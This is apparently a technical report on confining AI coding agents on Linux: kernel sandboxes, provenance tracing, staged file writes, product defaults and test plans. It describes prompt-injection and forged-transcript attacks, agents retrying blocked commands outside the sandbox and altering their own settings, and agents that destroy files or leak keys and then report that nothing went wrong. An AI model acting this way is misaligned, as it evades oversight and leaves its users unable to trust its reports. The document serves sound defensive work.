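Names in the transcript can be unreliable too. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent include a false sender label in the report it returned to its parent. Claude Code rewrote the label and Gemini CLI wrapped the report, so the label couldn't pass for a real one in either tool. In Codex CLI, nothing distinguished the false label from a real one. A log should therefore take identities from the kernel and the harness rather than from text that an agent supplies.

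An administrator's audit service can keep the kernel's records in files that the developer's account can't change. The harness normally runs under that account, so a separate process, such as a supervisor with its own user ID, needs to write the harness's half of the log. Sending a copy to another machine also protects the log from an agent that later gains administrator rights.

### Following files to other processes

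An agent can also affect processes outside its tree through the files it writes. For example, it might change a settings file that a scheduled job reads an hour later. The job was never in the agent's cgroup, and killing the tree doesn't undo the change.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, trace such connections with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel when chosen events occur. The system marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

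1. A child inherits its parent's mark.
2. A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it.
3. A process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
4. A parent gets the mark when a marked child exits.

Renaming a file doesn't remove its mark. The kernel programs send each event to an ordinary program, which builds a graph of what affected what. The kernel programs record only operations that succeeded, so the graph complements the records of refused attempts.

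In the main test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed the file. A separate monitoring script on the same machine then read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside an agent's application, did not record the later steps because nobody had connected the monitoring script to it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods, on both an AMD and an ARM machine.

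All 120 successes came from one prepared scenario, so they show that the system is repeatable but not how many real chains it would miss. The system doesn't follow memory-mapped files, pipes, network connections or io_uring, a faster Linux interface for reading and writing. Marks on files disappear when the machine restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards its cached information about a file, so an investigator should save the graph before restarting anything.

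The system can also mark too much. The fourth rule is a guess, because a parent may never use its child's output. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that when a process has lost its original parent, the mark may go to systemd instead. Taken literally, the first rule would then mark everything systemd starts afterwards, including programs unrelated to the agent.

On a workload of rapid process and file operations, tracing added 0.2% to 1.1% to the running time on the AMD machine and 3.5% on the ARM one, which is low enough to leave tracing on. So far, Agent-Warden only observes, and refusing operations or ending processes are left to future work.

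### Repairing the damage

**Half-written files.** The usual protection against a kill in the middle of replacing /out/table.csv is to write the new table under a temporary name and rename it when it is finished. The rename replaces the old file in one step, so other programs find one complete table or the other. The worker's Landlock rules forbid renaming, but the harness can do it after the worker exits normally, and can delete the temporary file otherwise. (Some sandboxes, such as Sandlock, can discard captured writes.)

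Locks may also need to be cleared. The kernel releases the locks it manages when the process holding them dies. Git and some other programs instead use a file as a lock, which remains after the process is killed and blocks the next run until somebody deletes it.

A database normally undoes an unfinished transaction when the program's connection breaks. But if a worker dies just after sending a commit request, the database may have saved the changes without the worker receiving confirmation. A new worker has to check the data before repeating the job, or it may enter the same survey twice.

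**Credentials.** Ending a process doesn't invalidate a key it has already copied. The developer should revoke every key the process tree could read, unless a reliable log shows that the tree didn't read it. A large practical benefit of narrow file rules is that the survey worker should have no keys on that list, while an agent with the developer's full rights would have many. In experiment E13, a real model had to read a secret from another process's environment variables. Codex CLI's agent printed the secret in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it each time. A secret in a tool's output also goes into the prompt, so copies may exist in the transcript and with the company that runs the model.

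Effects on other machines are the hardest to repair. No local mechanism can recall an email, a payment or a message on a public site, so the best remedy is often a further action, such as a correction or a refund. Li and colleagues suggest recording each step before it runs, as databases do, so that a recovery program can undo the reversible ones. They consider the meaning of "undo" for effects outside the sandbox an open problem.

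The agent may also have made changes that affect its next session. All three agents could change their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that only pre-approves edits. Later sessions treat notes in an agent's memory files as instructions, and notes in the user-level file apply to every project. Deleting a note doesn't remove the copy in the transcript. Claude Code's scheduled tasks also remain in a resumed session, although the one in the test didn't run within 200 seconds. Before restarting the agent, someone should compare these files with a clean copy.

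### Limiting restarts

Resuming the old session is convenient but risky. The transcript still contains whatever text misled the agent, and in 15 of 15 runs it kept the pages that the agents had fetched. All three agents also accepted a forged transcript record as a message from the user, in 24 of 24 attempts. Starting a new session with a fresh prompt avoids both problems but means repeating some work. A resumed session also doesn't keep its permission mode, so a script that restarts the agent has to set it again.

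A restart can also repeat actions that shouldn't happen twice. If the agent was killed after sending an email but before recording that it had, the new run may send the email again. Li and colleagues would allow automatic retries only for idempotent actions, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times. Writing the same table to the same file is idempotent, but sending a payment usually isn't.

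Without a limit on restarts, an agent may keep repeating a violation that its input causes. By default, systemd stops restarting a service automatically after five starts within 10 seconds, which suits a program that crashes immediately. An agent that works for a minute before each violation would never reach that limit, and every attempt would cost money and might repeat external effects. The limit for an agent should count violations per task over hours or days. systemd can also refuse to restart a service whose main process died from SIGSYS, which is a sensible setting for the survey worker. Running out of memory may justify a retry or two, but after a violation a person should read the log before the agent starts again.

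## How published designs and current products combine the controls

To enforce the survey worker's five-line declaration, a harness needs Landlock for the paths, a seccomp filter for sockets and new programs, and a supervisor that can end the process tree, and it must set these up in the right order every time it starts a command. Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox that Wang and Zheng described in May 2026, does all of this. Widely used coding agents combine fewer of these mechanisms, and some leave them off until the user turns them on.

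### How Sandlock divides the decisions

Sandlock is meant for developers' own machines, where an agent may start dozens of short commands a minute and the developer may not have administrator rights. It sorts rules by when the information needed to apply them becomes available:

| When the answer is known | Examples | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the command starts | Readable and writable folders, TCP ports, system calls that are always forbidden | Landlock and a seccomp filter |
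| When the command makes the call | The address of a connection, the web page it requests, a file write to hold back | The supervisor |
| Never safely | Starting a program whose arguments another process could change during the check | Nothing, so Sandlock denies the operation |

Sandlock uses the first row wherever it can, because the kernel can then enforce the rule without waiting for a supervisor. It handles a list of TCP ports this way, but a list of hosts needs the second row. Sandlock looks up each permitted host's IP address once, before the command starts, and the supervisor checks every connection against those addresses. An attacker therefore can't get access to another machine by later pointing a permitted name at it. But as with AgentBox, a site whose address changes becomes unreachable. The supervisor also handles UDP traffic, which Landlock couldn't restrict when Wang and Zheng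 wrote the paper. Linux 7.2 has since added UDP restrictions to Landlock.

Like OpenShell, Sandlock can apply rules to individual web requests by sending a command's traffic through a local proxy. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the command accepts a certificate from Sandlock that lets the proxy decrypt the request. Otherwise, Sandlock checks only where the connection goes.

The harness can also register a function that Sandlock calls before certain system calls, including those that start a program. Wang and Zheng give the example of "npm install", which needs network access to download the libraries a JavaScript project uses. The tests that follow often don't need it, so the function can remove network access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts.

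To make that decision, the function may need the new program's arguments, which are in memory that other threads can change. Sandlock therefore uses the kernel's debugging interface to freeze every thread and process that shares this memory before reading the arguments. If the machine's settings prevent this, Sandlock blocks the program from starting and returns EPERM.

Wang and Zheng warn that recognising a program by name isn't a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version. An install script that never starts the expected test runner would also keep its network access, so the fixed rules have to be strict enough on their own.

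The function can also withdraw access to a file path, but the paper doesn't explain how it applies that change in the kernel. A process can add Landlock layers only to itself, so a supervisor can't add one to a running worker. If the supervisor instead checks each openat call, it has to open the file itself to avoid the race over the path.

### The order of setup

Before it starts a command, Sandlock checks which version of Landlock the kernel has. It requires at least version 6, from Linux 6.12, and refuses to run on anything older. This is stricter than the best-effort approach that Salaün recommends. Sandlock then proceeds in a fixed order:

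1. The parent process forks a child.
2. The child applies the Landlock rules to itself.
3. The child installs the seccomp filter, which refuses some calls, refers others to the supervisor and allows the rest.
4. The child waits while the parent connects the supervisor to the filter's notifications.
5. The parent signals that it is ready, and the child loads the command.

Because of the wait in step 4, none of the command's own code runs before the supervisor is ready. No step needs administrator rights.

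Sandlock can also connect several commands with pipes, which pass one command's output to the next, and give each command its own rules. In the paper's example, the first command can read a private data folder, while the second receives the piped data but can't open the folder. Wang and Zheng propose this as a protection against prompt injection, which is most dangerous when one process has private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages out. A developer could block network access for the command that reads web pages, and keep web pages away from the command that has network access.

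The kernel enforces that separation but doesn't inspect what passes through the pipe, so a compromised first stage can still send misleading text to the second. The developer also has to find a way to divide the task so that no stage needs all three.

### Holding back file changes

Sandlock can keep a command's file changes separate until the harness or user decides what to do with them. When the survey worker writes to /out/table.csv, the supervisor puts the new version in another folder and leaves the original unchanged. If the worker reads the table again, it gets the new version, while files it hasn't changed come from the original folder. Directory listings combine both folders, so the worker appears to be using an ordinary folder.

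When the command ends, Sandlock can commit the changes to the real folder, discard them or keep them for inspection. A "dry run" option shows the changes without applying them. If a supervisor kills a worker halfway through a table, the harness can discard the unfinished version. A user who reviews the changes before committing them may also notice that an agent has overwritten last week's report.

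Sandlock doesn't hold back network traffic. Wang and Zheng suggest that a later version could keep outgoing web requests in the proxy until the user commits. That could work for a final message, but a program that needs a reply to continue would get stuck.

Intercepting file calls also requires a round trip to the supervisor for each call. Sandlock has a second method that avoids this by using BranchFS, a file system that captures the writes itself. BranchFS can limit the space the changes take up, and a worker that exceeds the limit gets the usual disk-full error.

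### Errors for most violations, termination for memory

Sandlock returns an error when a command opens a forbidden file or connects to an unlisted host. The harness's function can also set which error a call receives, or allow the call and flag it for review. The function has no option to kill the process.

Sandlock enforces each resource limit differently. If a command tries to start too many processes, the call fails with EAGAIN, which means "try again". If it requests too much memory, Sandlock terminates it. If it exceeds its share of processor time, Sandlock repeatedly pauses and resumes it. The paper doesn't explain why Sandlock terminates a command for exceeding the memory limit but not the process limit. One plausible reason is that a program can start another process once an earlier one has finished, but many programs can't recover from a failed request for memory.

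Sandlock counts the address space a program requests rather than the memory it uses, and some programs request far more than they use. Killing a process for exceeding its memory limit may therefore be too harsh. The count also misses some memory, such as growth of the main thread's stack. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for buggy programs but recommend control groups against hostile ones.

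### What the measurements cover

Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock. The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary, and the tests ran on one machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18.

Wang and Zheng first made ten checks that the rules work. Six tried something that Sandlock should block:

- reading a file outside the permitted folders
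- writing outside them
- connecting to an unlisted host
- reading a private folder from a stage without access to it
- exceeding a limit of four processes
- exceeding a memory limit of 64 MB

The other four checks made the first four attempts again in a permitted form. All ten had the right outcome, which confirms that the basic rules work and don't block everything. However, none of the checks tested ways around the rules, such as changing an argument while it is being inspected.

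The researchers measured startup time by running /bin/echo, a program that prints a line and exits. It took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, about 5 of which Sandlock added, and about 44 times as long in Docker. For an agent that runs 30 commands a minute, Sandlock would add about 0.15 seconds of waiting per minute and Docker about 8.

That comparison assumes a new container for every command, but a harness can start one container and use it for the whole session. The paper's feature table lists a startup time of about 30 milliseconds for firejail and bubblewrap, two lighter sandbox launchers, but the benchmarks don't include them. Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, so Sandlock's advantage over current products is probably much smaller than 44 to 1.

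The next test sent Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. The table gives median results from five runs.

| Measure | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |

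The differences between Sandlock and no sandbox are within the normal variation between runs. But this test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the kernel handled almost all the calls without the supervisor.

The network test described earlier gives a better idea of the supervisor's overhead. The supervisor added 35 microseconds to the median round trip and raised the 99th percentile from 33 to 114 microseconds. Docker's median was about the same as without a sandbox, because its traffic stays in the kernel once a connection is open. The paper doesn't measure the overhead of capturing file writes, which is probably the feature most likely to slow down a large software build.

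Python, make, Node.js and the Python testing tool pytest all ran under Sandlock without changes once the researchers had given them access to their temporary folders. The researchers leave a broader compatibility study to future work. They recommend a small virtual machine instead of Sandlock for running the code of customers who may attack each other, because Sandlock can't protect against flaws in the kernel.

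### What current products use on Linux

Claude Code and Codex rely mainly on bubblewrap, which uses namespaces to give a command its own view of the file system, where each folder can be writable, read-only or absent. Bubblewrap suits coding agents because it can make a folder read-only inside a writable project, which Landlock can't do within a single layer.

Both products use such exceptions to protect files that could give the agent more access later. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes the .git, .agents and .codex folders read-only inside an otherwise writable project. Anthropic lists a similar set for Claude Code, including its settings, the hooks that Git runs automatically and shell startup files.

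On Linux, Claude Code protects a file that doesn't exist yet by creating an empty read-only file in its place while a sandboxed command runs. It removes the empty file afterwards. If SIGKILL ends the session, the empty files stay behind and may prevent Claude Code from saving its settings.

Claude Code runs commands in a network namespace with no outside connection except through a proxy that checks host names. Programs that don't use the proxy, such as many database clients, can't connect even to a permitted host. An optional seccomp filter blocks UNIX sockets. Without it, a sandboxed command may be able to reach local services that act on its behalf.

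Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp and keeps Landlock as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Gemini CLI uses containers, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes the container programs Docker and Podman as the standard choices. Users can also run the container under gVisor, which handles the container's system calls in a separate program so that they don't go directly to the machine's kernel.

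NVIDIA's OpenShell can run other companies' agents, including Claude Code. A single command downloads a container image, applies a default policy for files, network and processes, and starts the agent inside the container (NVIDIA, 2026).

The table compares these products on Linux. They change often, so it gives the months of the documentation.

| Product | Mechanism | On by default? | What runs inside | If a required feature is missing | After a violation |
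|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October–November 2026) | bubblewrap, proxy, optional seccomp filter | No | Shell commands and everything they start | Runs commands without a sandbox, unless a setting makes it exit | Error; the model may ask to retry outside the sandbox |
| Codex CLI (May–July 2026) | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | Yes | Local commands and everything they start, but not MCP servers | Warns at startup; refuses some rules it can't enforce | Error or request for approval, depending on settings |
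| Gemini CLI (July–August 2026) | Docker or Podman container; gVisor or LXC as options | No | The whole program, or individual tools | Google's guide doesn't specify | Error; may ask the user for extra permissions |
| OpenShell (March 2026) | Container, Landlock, proxy | Yes, for agents started through it | The whole agent | Without Landlock, logs a warning and continues, unless set to abort | Refuses unlisted paths |

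None of these products' documentation describes killing a process for breaking a file or network rule. In this they resemble Docker and agentOS.

### Defaults and fallbacks

Codex has the strictest defaults of the three command-line agents. It lets commands write only in the project and temporary folders and blocks network access. It recommends read-only mode for project folders that aren't under version control, because unwanted changes there are harder to undo.

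Claude Code's sandbox starts only when the user runs "/sandbox" or changes a setting. Even then, commands can read almost the whole disk by default, including files that contain login keys. The user has to list the credentials to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list. Network restrictions make it harder to send a key out, but the key may still end up in the transcript.

Claude Code can avoid this by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real key. When a command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. A copied placeholder is useless anywhere else. To make the replacement, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires a setting that Anthropic still calls experimental.

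In Gemini CLI, the user turns on the sandbox with an option, an environment variable or a setting. Google's documentation is unclear about whether a newer feature that sandboxes individual tools is on by default. The guide explains how to turn it off, which suggests that it is on, but *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists it as off.

On 18 June 2026, Gemini CLI stopped working for free users and for subscribers to Google's consumer AI plans, according to Google (2026), though companies with certain licences and customers with paid API keys can still use it. Its successor is Antigravity CLI, whose sandbox is also off in a sample settings screen in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*.

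Even when the user has turned on the sandbox, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if bubblewrap isn't installed or the platform isn't supported. The setting "failIfUnavailable" makes Claude Code exit instead. This is the better choice for anyone who relies on the sandbox, for the same reason that OpenShell's "hard_requirement" is better than its default.

Codex handles this more cautiously. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex uses its own helper if bubblewrap is missing and warns the user at startup. The helper needs user namespaces, which some Linux distributions restrict. If Codex then has to use a weaker mechanism, it refuses policies with exceptions that the mechanism can't enforce. On macOS, it refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the selected policy.

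### What happens after a refusal

All three command-line agents have a way to continue when the sandbox blocks something. This lets ordinary work proceed, but how much protection remains depends on how each agent continues.

Gemini CLI shows the user which extra permissions a command needs, such as access to one folder. If the user agrees, the permissions apply only to that run. Codex asks for approval to go beyond the sandbox, and the user can have a second model review these requests. With approvals set to "never", Codex doesn't ask and has to work within the sandbox.

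Claude Code's model can retry a blocked command with the sandbox switched off. In Manual mode, the user has to approve the retry, and in Auto mode, a classifier reviews it. In bypass mode, the retry runs without anyone's approval, so the model can leave the sandbox whenever a command fails. A retry also runs without approval if an existing rule allows the command, so a user who once allowed every "curl" command, which fetches web pages, has also allowed curl to run outside the sandbox.

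Setting "allowUnsandboxedCommands" to false turns off these retries. Commands the user listed as exceptions still run outside the sandbox, so that list should be short. In bypass mode, the proxy also allows unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the host list.

Claude Code's newer approach to network access is narrower. In Auto mode, the model declares which extra hosts each command needs. The classifier reviews the command and the list of hosts together, and the approved hosts are available only to that command while it runs. This avoids the lingering access that a fixed list gives, but the agent writes the list itself, so the control relies heavily on the classifier.

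Codex's cloud version changes permissions between two stages of a job. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the user has supplied. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work and keeps the agent offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This is simpler than Sandlock's function for tightening rules, because the service controls when setup ends and doesn't have to recognise a particular program.

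### Restricting commands or the whole agent

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover its file tools, web tools, MCP servers or hooks. If the user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the built-in Read tool can still read it unless a separate harness rule prevents it. Anthropic argues that the built-in tools don't run arbitrary code, so the harness's rules can govern them. That argument doesn't apply to local MCP servers and hooks, which are separate programs that run with the user's full access.

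A sandbox that covers only commands, and not the harness, can have much tighter rules. The harness needs access that a command usually doesn't, such as a connection to the model's provider and permission to change its own settings.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a risk of including the harness in the boundary. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package, runs a whole process under bubblewrap or Seatbelt. To run Claude Code in it, the user has to allow connections to the model's provider and writes to Claude Code's configuration folder. The agent's commands get the same access, so they could add a hook that runs unrestricted in a later session. Anthropic therefore advises users to block writes to the files in that folder that Claude Code loads configuration from.

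The runtime protects some files automatically, but on Linux it lists them only at startup, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a Git repository that the agent creates during the session. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so it covers new repositories too. Anthropic recommends that users inspect the writable folders after an unattended run, including anything the session created on Linux.

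Anthropic suggests starting with the command sandbox for everyday work with a person present, but doesn't consider it enough for fully unattended runs. When the harness skips its usual approval requests, Anthropic says the whole agent should run inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. This is sound advice, since Li and colleagues found that both file tools and shells wrote outside the project folder in that mode.

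The strongest arrangement uses both boundaries, with broad rules for the whole agent and tighter ones for each command. However, bubblewrap often has trouble running inside a container, which may block the namespace operations bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case. If Codex's own sandbox can't start, OpenAI suggests turning it off and relying on the container, which leaves the agent's commands with access to everything the container can access. Landlock doesn't need namespaces, so it could work better as the inner layer if the container allows its system calls.

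Sandlock can apply different rules to different parts of an agent. A harness can start each shell command under its own rules, and an MCP server can do the same for each tool call. This would restrict some of the programs that Claude Code and Codex leave outside their sandboxes. But the server's developer has to add the feature, and the developer of a hostile server could leave it out. An agent can also apply Sandlock's fixed Landlock rules to itself after it has started, but it doesn't get the supervisor's features this way because those need a separate parent process.

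A company also has to make sure that its employees use the boundary it chooses. Administrators can require Claude Code's command sandbox through centrally managed settings. But Claude Code doesn't require a container, so a company that wants the whole agent in one needs other software to stop developers from running it elsewhere.

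## Testing the enforcement and finding what it does not cover

A sandbox's settings may not match what the kernel enforces, so a tester has to attempt both permitted and forbidden operations and then inspect the files, processes and connections. NVIDIA advises organisations to do this regularly. According to CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, the security company uses an automated test suite for the sandboxes in which its own agents practise attacks. Automation makes it practical to repeat the tests after every update to the kernel, the harness or the rules.

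### A test plan for the survey worker

OWASP recommends comparing a skill's declared permissions with its behaviour in a sandboxed test. For the survey worker, a small test program can apply the worker's rules to itself and then attempt one operation. A file containing a random string can stand in for a real login key, and a listening program on the same machine can stand in for an outside server.

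| Test | Expected result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the rules are active | "Seccomp" is 2, "NoNewPrivs" is 1, and the call that applies Landlock reported success | The process's status file under /proc; the launcher's log |
| Read /data/test.csv | Succeeds | The values appear in the worker's table |
| Create /out/table.csv | Succeeds | The file exists with the right contents |
| Write to /data/test.csv | Refused | The file is unchanged |
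| Delete an old table in /out | Refused | The table is still there |
| Read the marker in the developer's home folder | Refused | The random string appears in no output |
| Connect to the listener | Refused, or the process ends | The listener recorded no connection |
| Start another program | Refused, or the process ends | The worker's cgroup contains no new process |
| Start the worker on a kernel without Landlock | The launcher exits with an error | No worker process, and nothing new in /out |

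Testing permitted operations is as important as testing forbidden ones, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass every test that expects a refusal. Sandlock's ten checks paired the two. The tester should also run each forbidden operation once without the sandbox. If a forbidden connection fails there too, perhaps because nobody started the listener, its failure inside the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox blocked it.

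When two rules block the same operation, a test may not reveal that one is missing. The worker's seccomp filter refuses deletion before the call reaches Landlock, so the table's deletion test would pass even without the Landlock rule. Repeating the test without the filter checks Landlock separately. If the filter ends the process after a violation, each forbidden operation needs to be tested in a new process.

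The survey worker can't start child processes, so the tester should use the agent's shell to check that child processes inherit its restrictions. The shell can start a script that starts another program, which attempts the forbidden write. This should fail just as it does in the shell itself. The tester should also attempt the write through the harness's file tool, a hook and each local MCP server, since many products leave these outside the sandbox.

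For the last test in the table, the tester can use a virtual machine with an old kernel or with Landlock switched off at startup. OpenShell and Claude Code would fail an equivalent test with their default settings, because they continue without the missing protection. CrowdStrike's ward, a Landlock-based sandbox for agents, is stricter. If it can't load its configuration, it stops instead of starting the agent with an empty set of rules. A tester can check for this behaviour by deliberately damaging a copy of the policy file.

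### Why a blocked tool is not proof

These tests attempt each operation directly, without a model. An agent's own runs are useful too, but they are harder to interpret. Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa, in *Beyond Guardrails*, compared the two kinds of test on OpenShell and OpenClaw with a small model, qwen3.5:9b. They put an instruction in a project's README file telling the agent to read a marker outside the project and send it to a local server. They then tried three configurations:

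- a permissive one
- one that removed some of the agent's tools but left the underlying access unchanged
- a hardened one, in which only the administrator could read the marker and the tested network routes to the server were closed

| Configuration | Direct tests that read the marker | Direct tests that reached the server | Agent runs that obtained the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
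| Fewer tools | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Hardened | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 10 |

Removing tools did not change how often the agent obtained the marker. In the hardened configuration, the agent tried to read the marker in eight of ten runs and failed every time. It also completed its legitimate task in eight runs, compared with five in each of the other configurations, so the restrictions did not visibly interfere with the task. However, ten runs is a small sample, and the 95% Wilson interval for obtaining the marker in 0 of 10 runs extends to about 28%. The study also covers only one model and one marker.

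The network results show that a tester can easily mistake another kind of failure for enforcement. When it had fewer tools, the agent attempted a network operation in five runs, and the server recorded no contact. The direct tests had reached the server from the same configuration, so the agent's attempts may have failed for another reason, such as a malformed address or a timeout. Silva and colleagues therefore count an operation as denied only if the agent attempted it, the effect didn't occur, and a record shows that a rule caused the failure. The kernel's audit records can provide that evidence.

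They also ignore the agent's own account of what it did, and count data as stolen only if the server received the exact marker. The server received it once, in a later set of nine repeat runs.

### What 290 reports of file damage show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents' accounts of what they have done are unreliable. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's vulnerability database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

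The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand to define the categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output, so the counts depend partly on the agent's accuracy and their review. The percentages below describe the 207 incidents and attacks, but each excludes reports with unknown values and may therefore be based on fewer than 207.

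| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project 42% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover the files? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

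One agent erased a file and immediately afterward reported that no problems had occurred. A test that relied on agents' reports would have missed most of the damage.

The 42% figure implies that in roughly 58% of cases the harm stayed inside the project folder, where an agent normally has permission to write. Folder rules that confine the agent to the project would not have prevented those cases.

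The researchers also sorted all 290 reports by cause. A report can have several causes, so the numbers overlap.

| Where the failure lay | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147), rules too rigid for the task (130) |
| User's review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), prompts that didn't show the effect (31) |

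Prompt injection accounts for 21 reports, far fewer than ordinary mistakes. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created but deleted all the project's code. Among the guardrail failures, 77 reports involved shell commands that the rules on built-in tools didn't cover. Li and colleagues found the same gap in their experiments.

Another 41 involved sandboxes that blocked legitimate work while leaving accessible files unprotected. Overly strict rules can also cause harm indirectly. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

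These figures come from public reports, so they can't show how often agents damage files. They also can't show which product is safest, because the most popular products will attract the most reports. The share of users who noticed the damage immediately, 83%, is probably too high, since people don't report damage they haven't noticed.

### YoloFS: review the effects, then keep or discard them

Zhong and colleagues argue that users and agents lack both information about what a command does to files and control over those effects. Their remedy is YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files.

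YoloFS stages the agent's file changes by putting each new version in a separate store and leaving the original alone. A table in the kernel records which version the agent should see at each path. At the end, the user reviews the changes and commits or discards them, which the agent can't do. Sandlock holds back changes in a similar way.

YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command. The agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so the user can still see what happened.

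**Progressive permission** deals with actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret. Each path has one of five settings: allow, read-only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny. Before an access that needs approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If nobody answers in time, it refuses the access. A rule for a subfolder overrides the rule for the folder above it. The user can loosen or tighten rules during a run, whereas a process under Landlock can only tighten its rules.

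The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had hidden destructive effects. For example, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted source files. In some tasks, the agent could find the cause by reading one script, while in others the cause was inside a compiled program with no source code. A separate set of 112 routine tasks each involved a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file. A program automatically answered each agent's approval prompts, and a checker then compared the files with the expected result.

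| Configuration | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 corrected by the agent, 3 left for the user | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 10 failed, 1 question to the user | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex CLI | 11 questions to the user | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 10 failed, 1 question to the user | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 9 failed, 2 commands not run | 75% | 2.2 |

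Codex's sandbox stopped the commands, and Codex then asked for permission to run them outside the sandbox. The researchers don't count this as a success, because the request showed the commands but not their hidden effects.

The result for YoloFS is encouraging, especially since nobody told the agent to look for damage. But the claim that YoloFS prevented harm in all 11 tasks depends on the user rejecting the changes in three of them. In one of those three, a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and the agent treated the deletion as normal, as a tired user might well do too. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. The models date from early 2026, and current ones might do better with or without YoloFS.

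In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS took about as long as an ordinary file system, apart from 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. BranchFS, which Sandlock can use to capture writes, added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

### Permitted tools in harmful combinations

Changes that stay on the disk can be reviewed later, but data has to be checked before it leaves the machine. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University describe a leak caused by two permitted steps. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. If the configuration file contains a secret key, the agent publishes the key. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Permanently blocking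 either step would prevent ordinary work.

Their solution gives each tool call its own policy. An analyser first reads the tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer then wraps each effect in a small sandbox that takes its rules from the user's side. Before each call, a policy engine compares the listed effects with what the user currently allows and sends the sandboxes their limits. Once the project contains a secret key, the engine can hide the file containing the key from the publishing tool or turn off the tool's network access.

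The researchers compared this with three alternatives in three scenarios: saving a key to a file, editing confidential code with a tool that secretly reported usage data, and publishing a project. Each scenario had a harmless version and a harmful one.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox for all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
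| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The perfect score shows that the design can work, but not how often it would work in practice. Adam and colleagues assumed that somebody had already written the right policy for every call, which is probably the hardest part. The prototype also works only with tools written in Rust, and the tools' developers have to add the sandboxes.

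Fixed kernel rules can still prevent some combinations of actions. The survey worker can't publish anything it reads, because it has no network access. If an agent has to publish code, each file it sends must be allowed or blocked, and the kernel can't identify secret files unless somebody lists them.

### Valid credentials and remote services

Credentials can give an agent far more access than its task needs. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes this problem in an MCP server for GitHub. Users gave the server's tools blanket access to act on their behalf. A malicious or compromised tool could then read private projects and publish their contents in public ones. GitHub received valid credentials, so each request looked legitimate.

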